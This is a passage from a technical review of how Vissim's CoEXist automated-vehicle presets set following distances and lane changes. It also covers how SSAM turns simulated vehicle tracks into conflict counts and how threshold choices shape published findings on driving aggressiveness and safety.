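| CC3, start of braking | −10 s | −8 s | −6 s | −8 s |
| CC4 and CC5, following thresholds | ±0.1 m/s | ±0.1 m/s | ±0.1 m/s | ±0.35 m/s |
| CC6, effect of distance on perception | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.44 |
| CC7, small speed changes | 0.1 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² |
| CC8, acceleration from standstill | 3 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| CC9, acceleration at 80 km/h | 1.2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
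| Share of safety distance kept in a lane change | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Hardest braking forced on the vehicle behind in a necessary lane change | 2.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Hardest braking to let another vehicle in | 2.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Brick-wall option | On | Off | Off | Off |

The normal preset uses the human defaults for CC0, CC1, CC3, CC8 and CC9, so it drives like a human with much less wavering. The rail-safe logic has the same following values as the cautious preset, except that its CC8 is 2 m/s². It has no lane-changing values because it never changes lanes.

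CC3 shows how the presets differ when they catch up with a slower vehicle. With CC2 at zero, the vehicle has a distance of |CC3| × closing speed in which to lose the speed difference, so it needs a deceleration of

closing speed / (2 × |CC3|)

A vehicle closing at 10 m/s brakes at 0.5 m/s² in the cautious preset, 0.63 m/s² in the normal one and 0.83 m/s² in the all-knowing one. All three rates are gentle, but the all-knowing vehicle brakes about a third harder than the normal one, and anyone behind it has less time to see that it is slowing.

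### Following distances at 50 and 100 km/h

With desired distance = CC0 + CC1 × speed, the values give these distances to the vehicle ahead:

| Preset | 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, from CC0 and CC1 alone | 22.3 m | 43.2 m |
| Cautious, with the brick-wall option at 7.5 m/s² | 22.3 m | 52.9 m |
| Normal | 14.0 m | 26.5 m |
| All-knowing, behind an automated vehicle | 10.7 m | 20.4 m |
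| All-knowing, behind a human driver | 13.5 m | 26.0 m |
| Human default | 14.0 to 18.0 m | 26.5 to 30.5 m |

The all-knowing vehicle's two rows differ because, as a footnote explains, Olstam and colleagues apply the 0.7-second time gap only when the vehicle ahead is automated. Behind a conventional vehicle, the time gap returns to the human default of 0.9 seconds, and the all-knowing vehicle follows just half a metre closer than the normal one, a difference that comes entirely from CC0. If 20% of vehicles are automated and randomly distributed in the traffic, four out of five all-knowing vehicles have a human driver ahead, so switching the preset from normal to aggressive barely changes following distances.

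Modellers can easily omit this rule when copying the values, because Vissim stores time gaps for particular classes of leading vehicle in a separate list. If a modeller enters 0.7 as the general CC1 and leaves that list empty, the automated vehicle follows every vehicle at 0.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, it would drive 5.6 metres closer to human drivers than Olstam and colleagues intended.

Around human drivers, the aggressive preset differs from the normal one mainly in how it accelerates and merges. It can pull away at 4 m/s² instead of 3.5, if the vehicle type's own acceleration curves allow it. At the end of a slip road, it may force the driver behind to brake at 4 m/s² instead of 3. If it enters at 15 m/s in front of a human driver travelling at 25 m/s, that driver needs a gap of 12.5 metres to match its speed by braking at 4 m/s², or 16.7 metres at 3 m/s², ignoring reaction time. The aggressive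 vehicle can therefore cut in about four metres closer.

The lane-change factor has the opposite effect. At 100 km/h the normal vehicle needs 0.6 × 26.5 = 15.9 metres behind its new leader. If that leader is a human and the 0.9-second rule also holds during lane changes, the aggressive vehicle needs 0.75 × 26.0 = 19.5 metres, which makes it the more careful of the two on this measure.

Cooperative braking at 6 m/s² helps other vehicles merge, but it is twice as hard as a simulated human driver would brake in the same situation and could surprise a human driver following behind. All three automated presets can also change lanes to make room for other vehicles, an option that is off by default for simulated human drivers.

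### The brick-wall option

Unlike the other two presets, the cautious preset uses a Vissim option called "enforce absolute braking distance". A vehicle with this option keeps far enough back to stop without a collision even if the vehicle ahead stops instantly. In ordinary following, most drivers count on the vehicle ahead also needing distance to stop.

PTV Group's *Editing driving behavior parameters autonomous driving* sets the desired distance to at least the braking distance plus CC0:

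CC0 + v² / (2 × deceleration)

At 100 km/h and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the distance is 1.5 + 27.8² / 15 = 52.9 metres, or a time gap of 1.9 seconds. At 5 m/s² it is 78.7 metres, or 2.8 seconds. The formula leaves no time for the vehicle to react. A reaction time of half a second would add 14 metres at this speed.

At 50 km/h, the brick-wall distance at 7.5 m/s² is 14.4 metres, shorter than the 22.3 metres given by the 1.5-second time gap. The brick-wall rule begins to lengthen the following distance only at about 81 km/h. A study of cautious vehicles in a city therefore mainly tests the time gap, while a motorway study tests the brick-wall rule, and the motorway result depends on how hard the simulated cars can brake.

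The rule has a larger effect on lane changes, because the vehicle must have its full braking distance to both the new leader and the new follower. At 100 km/h, braking at 7.5 m/s², it needs a gap of about 110 metres, including its own length, compared with some 36 metres for the normal preset. This is longer than the 100 metres the timid car needed in the slip-road example at the start. A lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour at 100 km/h has one every 56 metres on average, and Olstam and colleagues accept that the cautious logic has difficulty changing lanes in heavy traffic.

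At crossings, the vehicle waits until the priority vehicle would have time to stop before the conflict area. For a priority vehicle at 50 km/h that can brake at 7.5 m/s², the interval is about 1.9 seconds, almost four times the default rear gap of half a second. The option works only where the modeller has marked conflict areas. It has no effect on crossing traffic at junctions regulated by priority rules, an older method in Vissim. The cautious preset can therefore be much more careful at a junction with conflict areas than at one with priority rules, where its caution depends on its other settings.

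### Two sets of numbers under one name

CoEXist had published different parameters for the all-knowing vehicle two years earlier. *Default behavioural parameter sets for Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (Sukennik and Kautzsch, 2018) gave it a time gap of 0.6 seconds and a lane-change factor of 0.5, with no exception for human-driven vehicles ahead. The slides at the project's final conference in March 2020, *Enabling "Automation-Ready" Transport Planning*, still listed the 0.6-second gap.

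At 100 km/h, the 2018 vehicle follows a human driver at 17.7 metres and the 2020 vehicle at 26.0 metres. When changing lanes, the 2018 vehicle needs 8.8 metres behind its new leader, compared with 19.5 metres for the 2020 vehicle. Two studies could therefore both report using CoEXist's all-knowing logic but simulate quite different vehicles, so a study needs to state its CC1 and lane-change factor as well as the preset's name.

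The documents are also inconsistent about whether to raise or lower settings from the human default. For the all-knowing vehicle, Sukennik and Kautzsch recommend leaving CC3, CC8 and CC9 at the default, but their own numbers make all three more aggressive. They also recommend a lane-change factor at or below the default of 0.6, but the value published in 2020 is 0.75.

### Which values rest on data

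The evidence is best for CC2 and CC4 to CC7, the settings that remove the fluctuations of human driving. CoEXist's researchers recorded automated cars following one another on a test track in Helmond, in the Netherlands, and found much smaller fluctuations than human drivers produce. They fitted Wiedemann 99 to the recordings to estimate the car-following parameters.

The time gaps have partial support. The distance to the car ahead grew almost linearly with speed, as CC0 + CC1 × speed requires, and the cars could follow at 0.6 seconds or less when they were in radio contact but left longer gaps without it. This supports giving the all-knowing vehicle a longer gap behind human drivers, but it doesn't establish 0.7 or 0.9 as the right numbers. Olstam and colleagues say that the rail-safe and cautious logics resemble existing prototypes, while the normal and all-knowing ones represent possible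 future capabilities, which tests of present vehicles can't fully calibrate.

The acceleration values come from the descriptions of the driving logics. Olstam and colleagues lowered the acceleration parameters CC8 and CC9 to make the cautious vehicle gentler and raised them for the all-knowing one. They had no field data on lane changes, so every lane-changing value in the table is an assumption. They also assumed a narrow range of speeds close to the limit, based on the manufacturers' expected liability. Sukennik and Kautzsch recommended no value for the sideways distance to other vehicles and cyclists because they had too little information.

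The best-supported settings are the same in all three presets. When following a human driver, the aggressive and normal presets differ only in CC3, the accelerations and the lane-changing values, which rest mostly or entirely on assumption. Comparing the two presets in mostly human traffic therefore measures the effect of those assumptions.

PTV Group presented the presets with varying confidence. Groves described the automated behavior in Vissim as based on real-world data from a public test track. In a 2020 guide, Sukennik warns that the presets are "not extensively tested and compared with the real world yet", explaining that few automated vehicles were on the roads in 2018 and that those could handle only following other vehicles, the simpler part of driving. Sukennik tells modellers to change the values if their assumptions differ.

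### What newer versions of Vissim have changed

The three presets are still in the Vissim 2025 manual, and PTV Group's list of important changes up to Vissim 2027 contains no revision of them. The new driving behaviors in the Vissim 2026 default file are for bicycles. However, the list covers only the most noteworthy changes, so it may omit a small revision, and the manual's description of the presets gives no values for CC1 or the lane-change factor. A modeller who wants to know whether a copy of Vissim uses 0.6 or 0.7 seconds for CC1 has to open the preset.

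PTV Group has put its newer work into separate models, and the CoEXist presets still use Wiedemann 99. *Neu in PTV Vissim 2026* (Pfriem, 2025) describes how the adaptive cruise control model introduced in Vissim 2025 is combined with an algorithm for automatic lane changes. With a standstill distance of 1 metre and a time gap of 0.7 seconds, the cruise control model has the same target following distance at 100 km/h as Wiedemann 99, 20.4 metres. The lane-changing algorithm has its own limit on how hard the vehicle behind may have to brake.

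Vissim 2025's tool for surrounding a test vehicle with difficult drivers has its own "aggressive" profile, unrelated to CoEXist. PTV Group's *Impact of preconfigured traffic behavior* lists time gaps of 0.75 to 1.0 seconds and a lane-change factor of 0.45 for this profile. At 100 km/h, an average driver with the profile follows at 25.6 metres, about the same distance as the all-knowing vehicle behind a human, but changes lanes with 11.5 metres to the new leader. The "very aggressive" profile needs 6.6 metres. The aggressive automated vehicle needs a larger gap to change lanes than Vissim's aggressive human drivers do.

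## How simulated movements become conflict counts

With any preset, the simulation produces a file of vehicle tracks, and other software then searches it for near-collisions. A common choice is the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), a free program from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) that uses conflicts as a surrogate for crashes. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) explains how the program works and compares its conflict counts with real crash records.

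### What SSAM does with the tracks

SSAM divides the road into squares about 15 metres wide so that it only has to compare vehicles that share a square. At each time step, it projects every vehicle 1.5 seconds ahead at its current speed. It takes the route from the trajectory file, which already contains the vehicle's next ten seconds. The projection therefore includes an upcoming lane change but ignores upcoming braking.

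SSAM draws each vehicle as a rectangle at its projected position. If two rectangles overlap, the pair is on a collision course. SSAM then shortens the projection by a tenth of a second at a time until the rectangles separate, which gives the pair's time to collision (TTC). It repeats this at every time step and keeps the lowest TTC. If the rectangles overlap at the vehicles' current simulated positions, SSAM records a crash with a TTC of zero.

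Once the pair has left the collision course, SSAM measures the post-encroachment time (PET), which is the time between the first vehicle leaving a spot and the second reaching it. By default, a conflict needs a TTC of no more than 1.5 seconds and a PET of no more than 5 seconds. SSAM measures PET only for pairs that were on a collision course, so a short time gap between vehicles is not enough. For example, if a car crosses half a second ahead of another and both hold their speed, their rectangles never overlap and SSAM counts no conflict.

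Finally, SSAM classifies each conflict by the angle between the vehicles' directions: rear-end below 30 degrees, crossing above 85 degrees, and lane-change in between. If the tracks include lane numbers, SSAM uses those first, so a conflict between two vehicles that stay in the same lane always counts as rear-end. FHWA adopted these rules after its earlier limits of 2 and 45 degrees misclassified rear-end conflicts on a curving roundabout as lane changes.

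### The measures and what they gauge

For two vehicles in one lane,

TTC = gap / closing speed

where the closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's. PET is the difference between two clock times:

PET = time the second vehicle arrives − time the first vehicle leaves

Neither measure shows how hard the collision would be to avoid. Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, review several that do, of which the most widely used is the deceleration rate to avoid a crash. This is the gentlest constant braking that brings the follower down to the leader's speed before contact:

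required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap)

SSAM does not calculate the required deceleration, but it does record the speed difference, DeltaS, which gauges how severe a collision would be:

DeltaS = ‖v₁ − v₂‖

v₁ and v₂ are velocities, so DeltaS depends on the vehicles' directions as well as their speeds. For two cars each travelling at 15 m/s, DeltaS is zero if they go the same way, 21 m/s if they cross at right angles and 30 m/s if they meet head-on. SSAM also estimates DeltaV, the change in each vehicle's velocity if the two collided and moved on together. For cars of equal weight, DeltaV is half of DeltaS.

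SSAM also reports the second vehicle's hardest actual braking, but stores it as a negative number, which is easy to misread. In *Predicting Conflict Severity and Safety Impacts of Automated Vehicles*, Sekadakis, Oikonomou and colleagues fitted a statistical model of severe conflicts, found a negative coefficient for this variable and concluded that stronger braking makes severe conflicts less likely. Unless they had reversed the sign beforehand, the coefficient means that conflicts with harder braking were more often severe.

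Combining the formulas for TTC and required deceleration gives

required deceleration = closing speed / (2 × TTC)

At the 1.5-second threshold, a car closing at 2 m/s in a slow queue needs to brake at only 0.7 m/s², which is barely noticeable. A car closing at 20 m/s needs 6.7 m/s², an emergency stop. SSAM counts each as one conflict. A total can therefore consist mostly of gentle encounters in queues, and a setting that changes queue length will change the total.

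### One disturbance, four followers

Suppose a vehicle is following another at 20 m/s when the one ahead suddenly slows by 10 m/s. The gaps below are the presets' desired distances at 20 m/s.

| Follower | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration | Conflict at 1.5 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, behind an automated vehicle | 15.0 m | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | Yes |
| Aggressive, behind a human driver | 19.0 m | 1.9 s | 2.6 m/s² | No |
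| Normal | 19.5 m | 1.95 s | 2.6 m/s² | No |
| Cautious | 31.5 m | 3.15 s | 1.6 m/s² | No |

The disturbance is the same in every row, but SSAM counts it as a conflict only in the first, where the TTC equals the threshold. Even there, the vehicle needs only firm braking. If a modeller omits the longer time gap behind human drivers, every aggressive vehicle follows at 15 metres, and SSAM counts the same disturbance as a conflict wherever it occurs.

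The example is simplified, since a real leader takes time to slow down and the follower responds meanwhile. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the leader brakes to a stop at 5 m/s², a follower that brakes equally hard 0.5 seconds later is never more than 2.5 m/s faster than the leader. It stops 5 metres behind the leader and its TTC never drops below 2.25 seconds, so there is no conflict. If it takes 1.1 seconds to respond, it hits the leader. The count therefore depends on how quickly the simulated vehicle reacts as well as on the gap it keeps.

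When two cars travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero, so they have no TTC, however short the gap. A car 5 metres behind another at 30 m/s (108 km/h) has a time gap of 0.17 seconds, which is too short for any human to drive safely, but SSAM finds no conflict if the speeds match. Cars using the automated presets keep within about 0.1 m/s of the leader's speed while following, so at a gap of 15 metres their TTC is at least about 150 seconds.

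Ordinary approaches to a slower vehicle don't produce conflicts either, because even the aggressive preset starts braking about six seconds ahead. Shortening the time gap changes the conflict count only when something disturbs the traffic, such as a cut-in or the end of a queue, so the result depends on how many disturbances the modelled road contains.

### How well simulated conflicts match crashes

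FHWA tested SSAM on 83 signal-controlled four-way intersections in British Columbia. It modelled each one in Vissim, simulated the morning peak hour five times and compared the average number of conflicts with insurance records of crashes between vehicles. The rank correlation between simulated conflicts and real crashes was 0.463, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rank correlation between daily traffic and real crashes was 0.788.

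The best-fitting equation was

crashes per year = 0.119 × (conflicts per hour)^1.419

The conflict equation explained 41% of the variation in crashes, compared with 68% for an equation that used only traffic volumes. FHWA noted that volume-based equations in earlier studies had explained 25 to 41%, so the conflict equation's result was respectable for the field. It also noted that the simulation covered only the morning peak, whereas the crashes happened at all hours. Daily traffic was 20 times the peak-hour traffic at some intersections and 51 times at others.

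The simulation failed most clearly on crossing conflicts. Crossing events made up 20% of the crashes but only 0.2% of the simulated conflicts, about one every ten hours at each intersection. FHWA suspected the yielding rules its modellers added to stop simulated vehicles from driving through one another. It also blamed the 5-second PET limit, which excludes cases where a driver starts to turn, stops abruptly and completes the turn much later. The validation therefore offers almost no support for conclusions about gap acceptance at crossings, where an aggressive setting could matter a lot.

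Busy intersections have more conflicts and more crashes, so traffic volume alone can produce a correlation between the two. To remove its influence, FHWA estimated how many crashes and conflicts to expect at each intersection given its traffic, then looked for intersections with too many. It found 20 with excess crashes and 12 with excess conflicts, but only one had both. Chance alone would have produced about three. When FHWA ranked the intersections by the size of the excess, the correlations between the crash and conflict rankings were 0.001 and 0.033. It cautioned that its two prediction equations curve in opposite directions, which may have distorted the comparison. This test is still the most relevant to aggressiveness studies, because they compare settings under the same traffic demand and can't rely on differences in volume.

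In earlier work on the method, the U.S. Department of Transportation defended it by arguing that simulated conflicts only need to reproduce the relative differences between designs, or perhaps just their order, rather than predict the number of crashes. FHWA tried this with 11 pairs of intersection designs. According to its project summary, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, one design often had more conflicts while the other had more severe ones, so the order depended on which measure the analyst preferred. Sekadakis and colleagues saw a similar split when they simulated automated shuttles, which raised the conflict rate at four of five sites but slightly lowered the odds that a conflict was severe.

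The conflict count also depends on the simulator. FHWA modelled one intersection in four programs for the same morning hour, and SSAM found 85 conflicts in the tracks from Vissim, 271 from Aimsun, 427 from Paramics and 2,178 from TEXAS. An analyst could not correct for these differences with a constant factor, because at another intersection Paramics produced fewer conflicts than Vissim, 46 against 59.

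The link to crashes is better supported for conflicts observed in real traffic. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found a statistically significant association between observed conflicts and crashes. Indiana Department of Transportation's *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* gives a method for estimating an intersection's yearly right-angle collisions from the number of short PETs measured there. This work links real near-misses to crashes, but it doesn't show that simulated drivers have near-misses in the same places, or for the same reasons, as real ones. FHWA's comparison tested the link between simulated and real conflicts together with the link between real conflicts and crashes, so a problem with either could explain its weak correlations.

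In a 2026 simulation, *Human Driver Temperament* modelled an attacker who blocks the radio messages that tell automated cars when a traffic light will change. Cars that kept driving without this information ran red lights 1.7 times as often as before. But the attack also cleared the queues at the lights, so rear-end conflicts fell, most of all among aggressive human drivers. An analyst who looked only at rear-end conflicts would have wrongly concluded that the attack made the intersection safer. An aggressiveness setting that shortens queues can lower the rear-end count in the same way.

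### The dispute over thresholds

The 1.5-second threshold comes from field studies of human drivers, in which observers usually did not consider conflicts with a longer time to collision (TTC) severe enough to record. In 2020, Sukennik questioned whether the threshold holds for automated vehicles, especially those using the all-knowing preset, but there was too little crash data on automated vehicles at intersections to check.

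The doubt has a basis in the mechanics. A follower that reacts after a delay r and can then brake at a rate b avoids a collision if the gap is at least closing speed × r + closing speed² / (2b). Dividing by the closing speed gives

shortest safe TTC = r + closing speed / (2b)

At a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 7.5 m/s², a human who reacts in 1.1 seconds needs a TTC of about 1.8 seconds, while software that reacts in 0.5 seconds needs about 1.2. This supports lowering the threshold for automated vehicles by roughly the difference in reaction time, for example to 1.0 second. But at a closing speed of 20 m/s, the software also needs about 1.8 seconds. So a fixed threshold in seconds is too strict at some closing speeds and too lax at others, for both human drivers and software.

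Researchers have lowered the threshold by more than this reasoning supports. In *Safety evaluation via conflict classification during automated shuttle bus service operations*, Ziakopoulos, Oikonomou and colleagues used 0.5 seconds for automated vehicles because these stop closer to the vehicle ahead. In their simulation of a Madrid district, automated cars reacted in 0.4 seconds and could brake at 9 m/s² on average. By the formula above, such a car needs a TTC of 0.96 seconds at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and 0.5 seconds is enough only up to 1.8 m/s, as in a slow queue. A car closing at 10 m/s that had not begun to brake with 0.7 seconds left could not avoid a crash, but it would not be counted as a conflict unless its TTC fell further. The simulation also recorded positions only every 0.4 seconds, so it could miss a brief drop below the threshold.

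Using separate thresholds creates a further problem for studies of penetration rate. If a researcher applies a 1.5-second threshold to human drivers and a 0.5-second threshold to automated vehicles, the conflict total falls as the automated share rises, even if every vehicle drives the same way. This happens because the relabelled vehicles are judged by a more lenient threshold. A lower threshold makes sense only where the automated vehicle has to react, because a human driver behind it still needs human reaction time.

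Some researchers use braking instead. *Human Driver Temperament* counts hard braking from 4 m/s² upwards, alongside TTC and PET. Required deceleration rises with closing speed, so it separates a slow queue from an emergency. But it does not account for reaction time, and Li and colleagues point out that it applies only to vehicles travelling in line. It also needs its own threshold. In the table above, a limit of 4 m/s² gives no conflicts, 3 m/s² gives one and 2.5 m/s² gives three. Actual braking can also mislead. The aggressive preset may brake at up to 6 m/s² to let another vehicle into its lane, and a 4 m/s² limit would record this yielding as a dangerous event.

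The result then depends on which threshold the analyst chooses, and a researcher who has seen the counts could pick the one that suits the conclusion. Reporting several thresholds partly solves this and takes little extra work, because SSAM lists the TTC of every conflict and can filter the list afterwards. If the aggressive preset has more conflicts than the cautious one at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, the ranking is the same whichever of the three is used. A ranking that reverses between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds is weak evidence for either setting.

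TTC is too imprecise for small differences around a threshold to mean much. Li and colleagues compared the simple one-lane formula with a three-dimensional model of vehicle movement and found that the formula was off by about 20% for values below 1.5 seconds and by as much as 300% for longer ones. SSAM avoids part of this error by projecting vehicles as rectangles along curved paths, but it still assumes constant speed.

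### Impossible crashes and unequal exposure

FHWA found that simulated vehicles sometimes drive through each other in all four programs. In Vissim, for example, vehicles on two overlapping stretches of road may not react to each other unless the modeller adds a rule. SSAM records these events as conflicts with a time-to-collision (TTC) of zero, the most severe value, although most of them are modelling errors.

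Researchers therefore delete these simulated crashes. FHWA removed every conflict with a TTC of zero, and Sekadakis and colleagues removed those of 0.1 seconds or less. With the simulated crashes left in, crossing conflicts made up 1.7% of FHWA's total instead of 0.2%, so most of the crossing conflicts were vehicles passing through each other. The deletion is reasonable, but it may not affect all settings equally. If an aggressive preset produces more simulated crashes at merges, the filter removes more of its conflicts, including any collisions the setting caused. Studies should report how many conflicts they deleted for each setting.

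Conflict totals also need a measure of exposure, because an aggressiveness setting can change how much traffic the road carries. Suppose a road serves 1,800 vehicles in an hour with 90 conflicts, and shorter time gaps let it serve 2,200 vehicles with 99 conflicts. The total rises by 10%, but the rate falls from 5 to 4.5 conflicts per 100 vehicles. The shorter gaps would therefore look more dangerous in a study that reports only the total and safer in one that reports only the rate.

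The choice of denominator matters most when a setting changes speed. Sekadakis and colleagues divide by vehicle-kilometres, while *Human Driver Temperament* divides by the time that vehicles spend near the intersection. For example, 1,000 vehicle-kilometres take 20 vehicle-hours at 50 km/h and 40 at 25 km/h. If a cautious setting halves the speed in this way and the number of conflicts stays at 100, the rate per kilometre is unchanged, but the rate per hour falls from 5 to 2.5.

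Dividing conflicts by exposure does not fully remove the effect of traffic volume. In FHWA's equations, doubling the traffic on both roads of an intersection multiplies real crashes by about 3.3 but simulated conflicts by only 1.7. As traffic grows, the simulated conflict rate per vehicle falls while the real crash rate rises. Comparing two settings at the same demand avoids this problem only if the same number of vehicles get through the simulation under both, which is not the case when a cautious setting leaves vehicles stranded on a slip road.

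## What simulations find when the aggressiveness setting is changed

Early simulations of conflicts mostly varied the share of automated vehicles rather than how those vehicles drove. Two that became reference points, both run in Vissim, were by Morando and three colleagues (2018), who modelled a signalised intersection and a roundabout, and by Papadoulis's team (2019), who modelled 44 kilometres of motorway. Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues (2023), in *Studying traffic safety during the transition period*, report that Morando's group found 20 to 65% fewer conflicts at the intersection and 29 to 64% fewer at the roundabout when between half and all of the vehicles were automated. Andreotti, Selpi and Boyraz Baykas (2023), in *Potential impact of autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic from simulation*, give the roundabout figures for full automation only. On the motorway, conflicts fell by 12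 to 47% with a quarter of the vehicles automated, 50 to 80% with half, and 90 to 94% with all.

Later simulations did not always agree. Miqdady and colleagues' review reports that Guériau and Dusparic found 30% more conflicts at low penetration rates of automated vehicles and 50 to 80% fewer at high ones. Xie's team found that higher levels of automation could bring more conflicts. Different thresholds for counting a conflict explain part of the disagreement. Xie's team applied 1.5 seconds to every vehicle, while Morando's group applied 1.0 or 0.75 seconds when both vehicles were automated, which lowers the count regardless of how the vehicles drive. But Papadoulis's team also used 1.5 seconds throughout and still found a large fall in conflicts, so the way each team modelled its automated vehicles must matter too.

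Since Vissim added the presets in late 2018, researchers have been able to change only the driving style while keeping the road and traffic the same.

### Three signalised junctions

Azam, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic under different Demand Conditions*, simulated a hypothetical four-way signalised intersection with two lanes on each approach at four levels of traffic. They ran each scenario ten times and applied a TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds to every vehicle. With 1,000 vehicles an hour, a fully cautious fleet had 26 conflicts, a normal one 38 and an aggressive one 51, against 32 for conventional traffic. With 4,000 vehicles an hour, the order reversed, with 558 conflicts for the cautious fleet, 198 for the normal one and 183 for the aggressive one, against 363 for conventional traffic. The cautious fleet still had fewer conflicts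 than the aggressive one at 2,000 vehicles an hour (53 against 102), but had more at 3,000 (240 against 156).

Azam and colleagues give conflict counts only for fully automated or fully conventional fleets, so the counts are not direct evidence about mixed traffic. The conventional fleet also included trucks, three-wheelers and motorcycles, and the smaller vehicles could ride anywhere across the lane. Replacing that fleet with identical automated cars changes the vehicles as well as the driving, so comparing the presets with each other isolates the effect of driving behavior better than comparing them with human drivers.

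In a simulation of a real interchange, the result depended on the threshold. Arshad, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Control Delay & Safety*, modelled an interchange in Dubai's Business Bay district with two closely spaced signalised intersections and 5,227 vehicles in the morning peak hour. They replaced 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the cars with automated vehicles using each preset in turn, which made 13 scenarios including the all-human run. Trucks and buses, 3% of the traffic, stayed conventional.

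With a threshold of 1.5 seconds for all vehicles, conflicts rose with the automated share under all three presets, except that a fleet in which half the cars were aggressive had 2.3% fewer conflicts than the human drivers. Arshad and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 1.0 second wherever the following vehicle was automated. With that change, a fully aggressive fleet had 453 conflicts, a normal one 646 and a cautious one 1,491, compared with 881 for human drivers.

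Arshad and colleagues conclude that a fleet made up entirely of aggressive automated vehicles is safest, but this holds only under the more lenient threshold for automated cars, a time-to-collision (TTC) of 1.0 second. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the same fleet had more than 881 conflicts, so more than 428 of its encounters must have had a TTC between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7.5 m/s² can cope with a TTC of 1.0 second up to a closing speed of 7.5 m/s. Whether those encounters can fairly be discarded depends on their closing speeds, which the paper does not give. The result for cautious vehicles does not have this problem, because a stricter threshold could only add to their 1,491 conflicts.

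Whether an automated vehicle is aggressive also depends on how the human drivers in the model behave. Arshad and colleagues adjusted the Wiedemann 74 settings until the simulated queues matched those they had filmed. With the fitted values, an average human driver at 50 km/h aims to stay 6.9 metres behind the car ahead. At that speed, automated vehicles keep 9.3 metres on the aggressive preset and 14.0 on the normal one. They follow more closely than the humans only below about 27 km/h on the aggressive preset and below about 9 km/h on the normal one. Matching queue lengths does not test whether real drivers in Dubai follow this closely.

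The third junction is a four-way signalised intersection in Ankara that carried 5,386 vehicles in a morning peak hour. *Comparative conflict analysis of human-driven and autonomous vehicles at signalized intersections* (Albdairi, Almusawi and Qadri, 2024) reports conflict counts for every preset, penetration rate and type of conflict. With only human drivers, there were 107 conflicts. With a quarter of the vehicles automated, there were 102 with the cautious preset, 74 with the normal one and 95 with the aggressive one. With all vehicles automated, there were 123, 86 and 125, respectively.

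Albdairi and colleagues then gave the eastern and western approaches of the modeled junction three lanes instead of two, to match the queues they had seen, and prevented vehicles from changing lanes until they reached the exits. Conflicts among human drivers fell from 107 to 29. Full automation now produced 8 conflicts with the cautious preset, 10 with the normal one and 20 with the aggressive one.

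These counts contradict the paper's abstract, which states that aggressive vehicles reduced conflicts in the first layout and brought the greatest improvement in the second. In the first layout, aggressive vehicles had fewer conflicts than human drivers only when they made up half of the traffic or less. When all vehicles were automated, changing the layout removed 93% of the cautious fleet's conflicts and 84% of the aggressive fleet's. The counts may also be unreliable. The average TTC of the conflicts among human drivers in the first layout was 0.21 seconds, so many of them were probably vehicles driving through one another, a modelling error that FHWA deletes from its counts.

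All three junction studies gave the aggressive preset a time gap of 0.6 seconds. Azam and colleagues took their values from Vissim 2022 and list that gap with a lane-change factor of 0.75, so Vissim combined CoEXist's time gap from 2018 with its lane-change factor from 2020.

### A corridor, a toll road and five shuttle sites

Simulations of longer stretches of road provide more information about throughput than about conflicts. Dinar, Qurashi and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Humanlike Behaviors of Connected Autonomous Vehicles Affect Traffic Conditions*, modelled a busy three-kilometre corridor in Munich at peak-hour traffic and at 20% below and above it. Travel times were longer with cautious automated vehicles than with normal ones, and shorter with aggressive ones. Travel times were lowest when automated vehicles made up 50 to 70% of the traffic, and the trend in conflicts changed direction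 at 50 to 60%. Dinar and colleagues attribute these turning points to each automated vehicle taking only a limited number of surrounding vehicles into account.

Their conflict results are hard to use. They discuss conflicts by traffic level and by whether the automated vehicles communicated, but not by preset. They also state that a time-to-collision threshold of 0.75 seconds gives more conflicts than one of 1.5 seconds. That cannot happen with the same vehicle tracks, because any encounter below 0.75 seconds is also below 1.5 seconds.

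The researchers also varied eight driving settings one at a time with 60% of the vehicles automated. Travel time responded most to the number of vehicles considered, the distance the vehicle looks back, and the minimum clearance in front and behind. It responded less to the time gap, the setting most people would associate with aggressiveness. This ranking partly reflects how widely the researchers varied each setting, but the presets do differ in more than following distance, including in the number of vehicles considered.

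*Comparing Dynamic Traffic Flow Between Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found the same order of presets for speed and volume on a toll road in Jakarta. The maximum volume was 1,231 vehicles an hour for human drivers, 4,329 for a fully cautious fleet and 6,187 for a fully aggressive one. The order is plausible, but the differences are too large. Cautious vehicles keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds, longer than the 0.9-second human default, so a cautious fleet should not carry three and a half times as much traffic on the same road. Something other than driving style must differ between the runs. The paper also concludes that cautious vehicles improve safety, although it does not count conflicts.

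CoEXist's researchers simulated four types of road. Olstam and colleagues report that throughput changes ranged from large decreases to large increases, depending on the driving logic and the share of vehicles that were automated.

Sekadakis and colleagues simulated traffic with and without automated shuttles at five pilot sites, but did not vary the shuttles' aggressiveness preset. With the shuttles, conflicts per vehicle-kilometre rose by 27% at Trikala in Greece, by 14 to 29% at Carabanchel in Madrid depending on the type of vehicle, by 1 to 2% at Villaverde, also in Madrid, and by about 1% in Graz. They fell by 5% on a campus in Linköping. Sekadakis and colleagues attribute the increases to the shuttles' low speed. The rise at Trikala amounts to roughly one extra conflict for every 1,000 vehicle-kilometres, because the rate there was only about 0.005 conflicts per vehicle-kilometre even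 with the shuttles running. The rate in Graz was more than 100 times as high.

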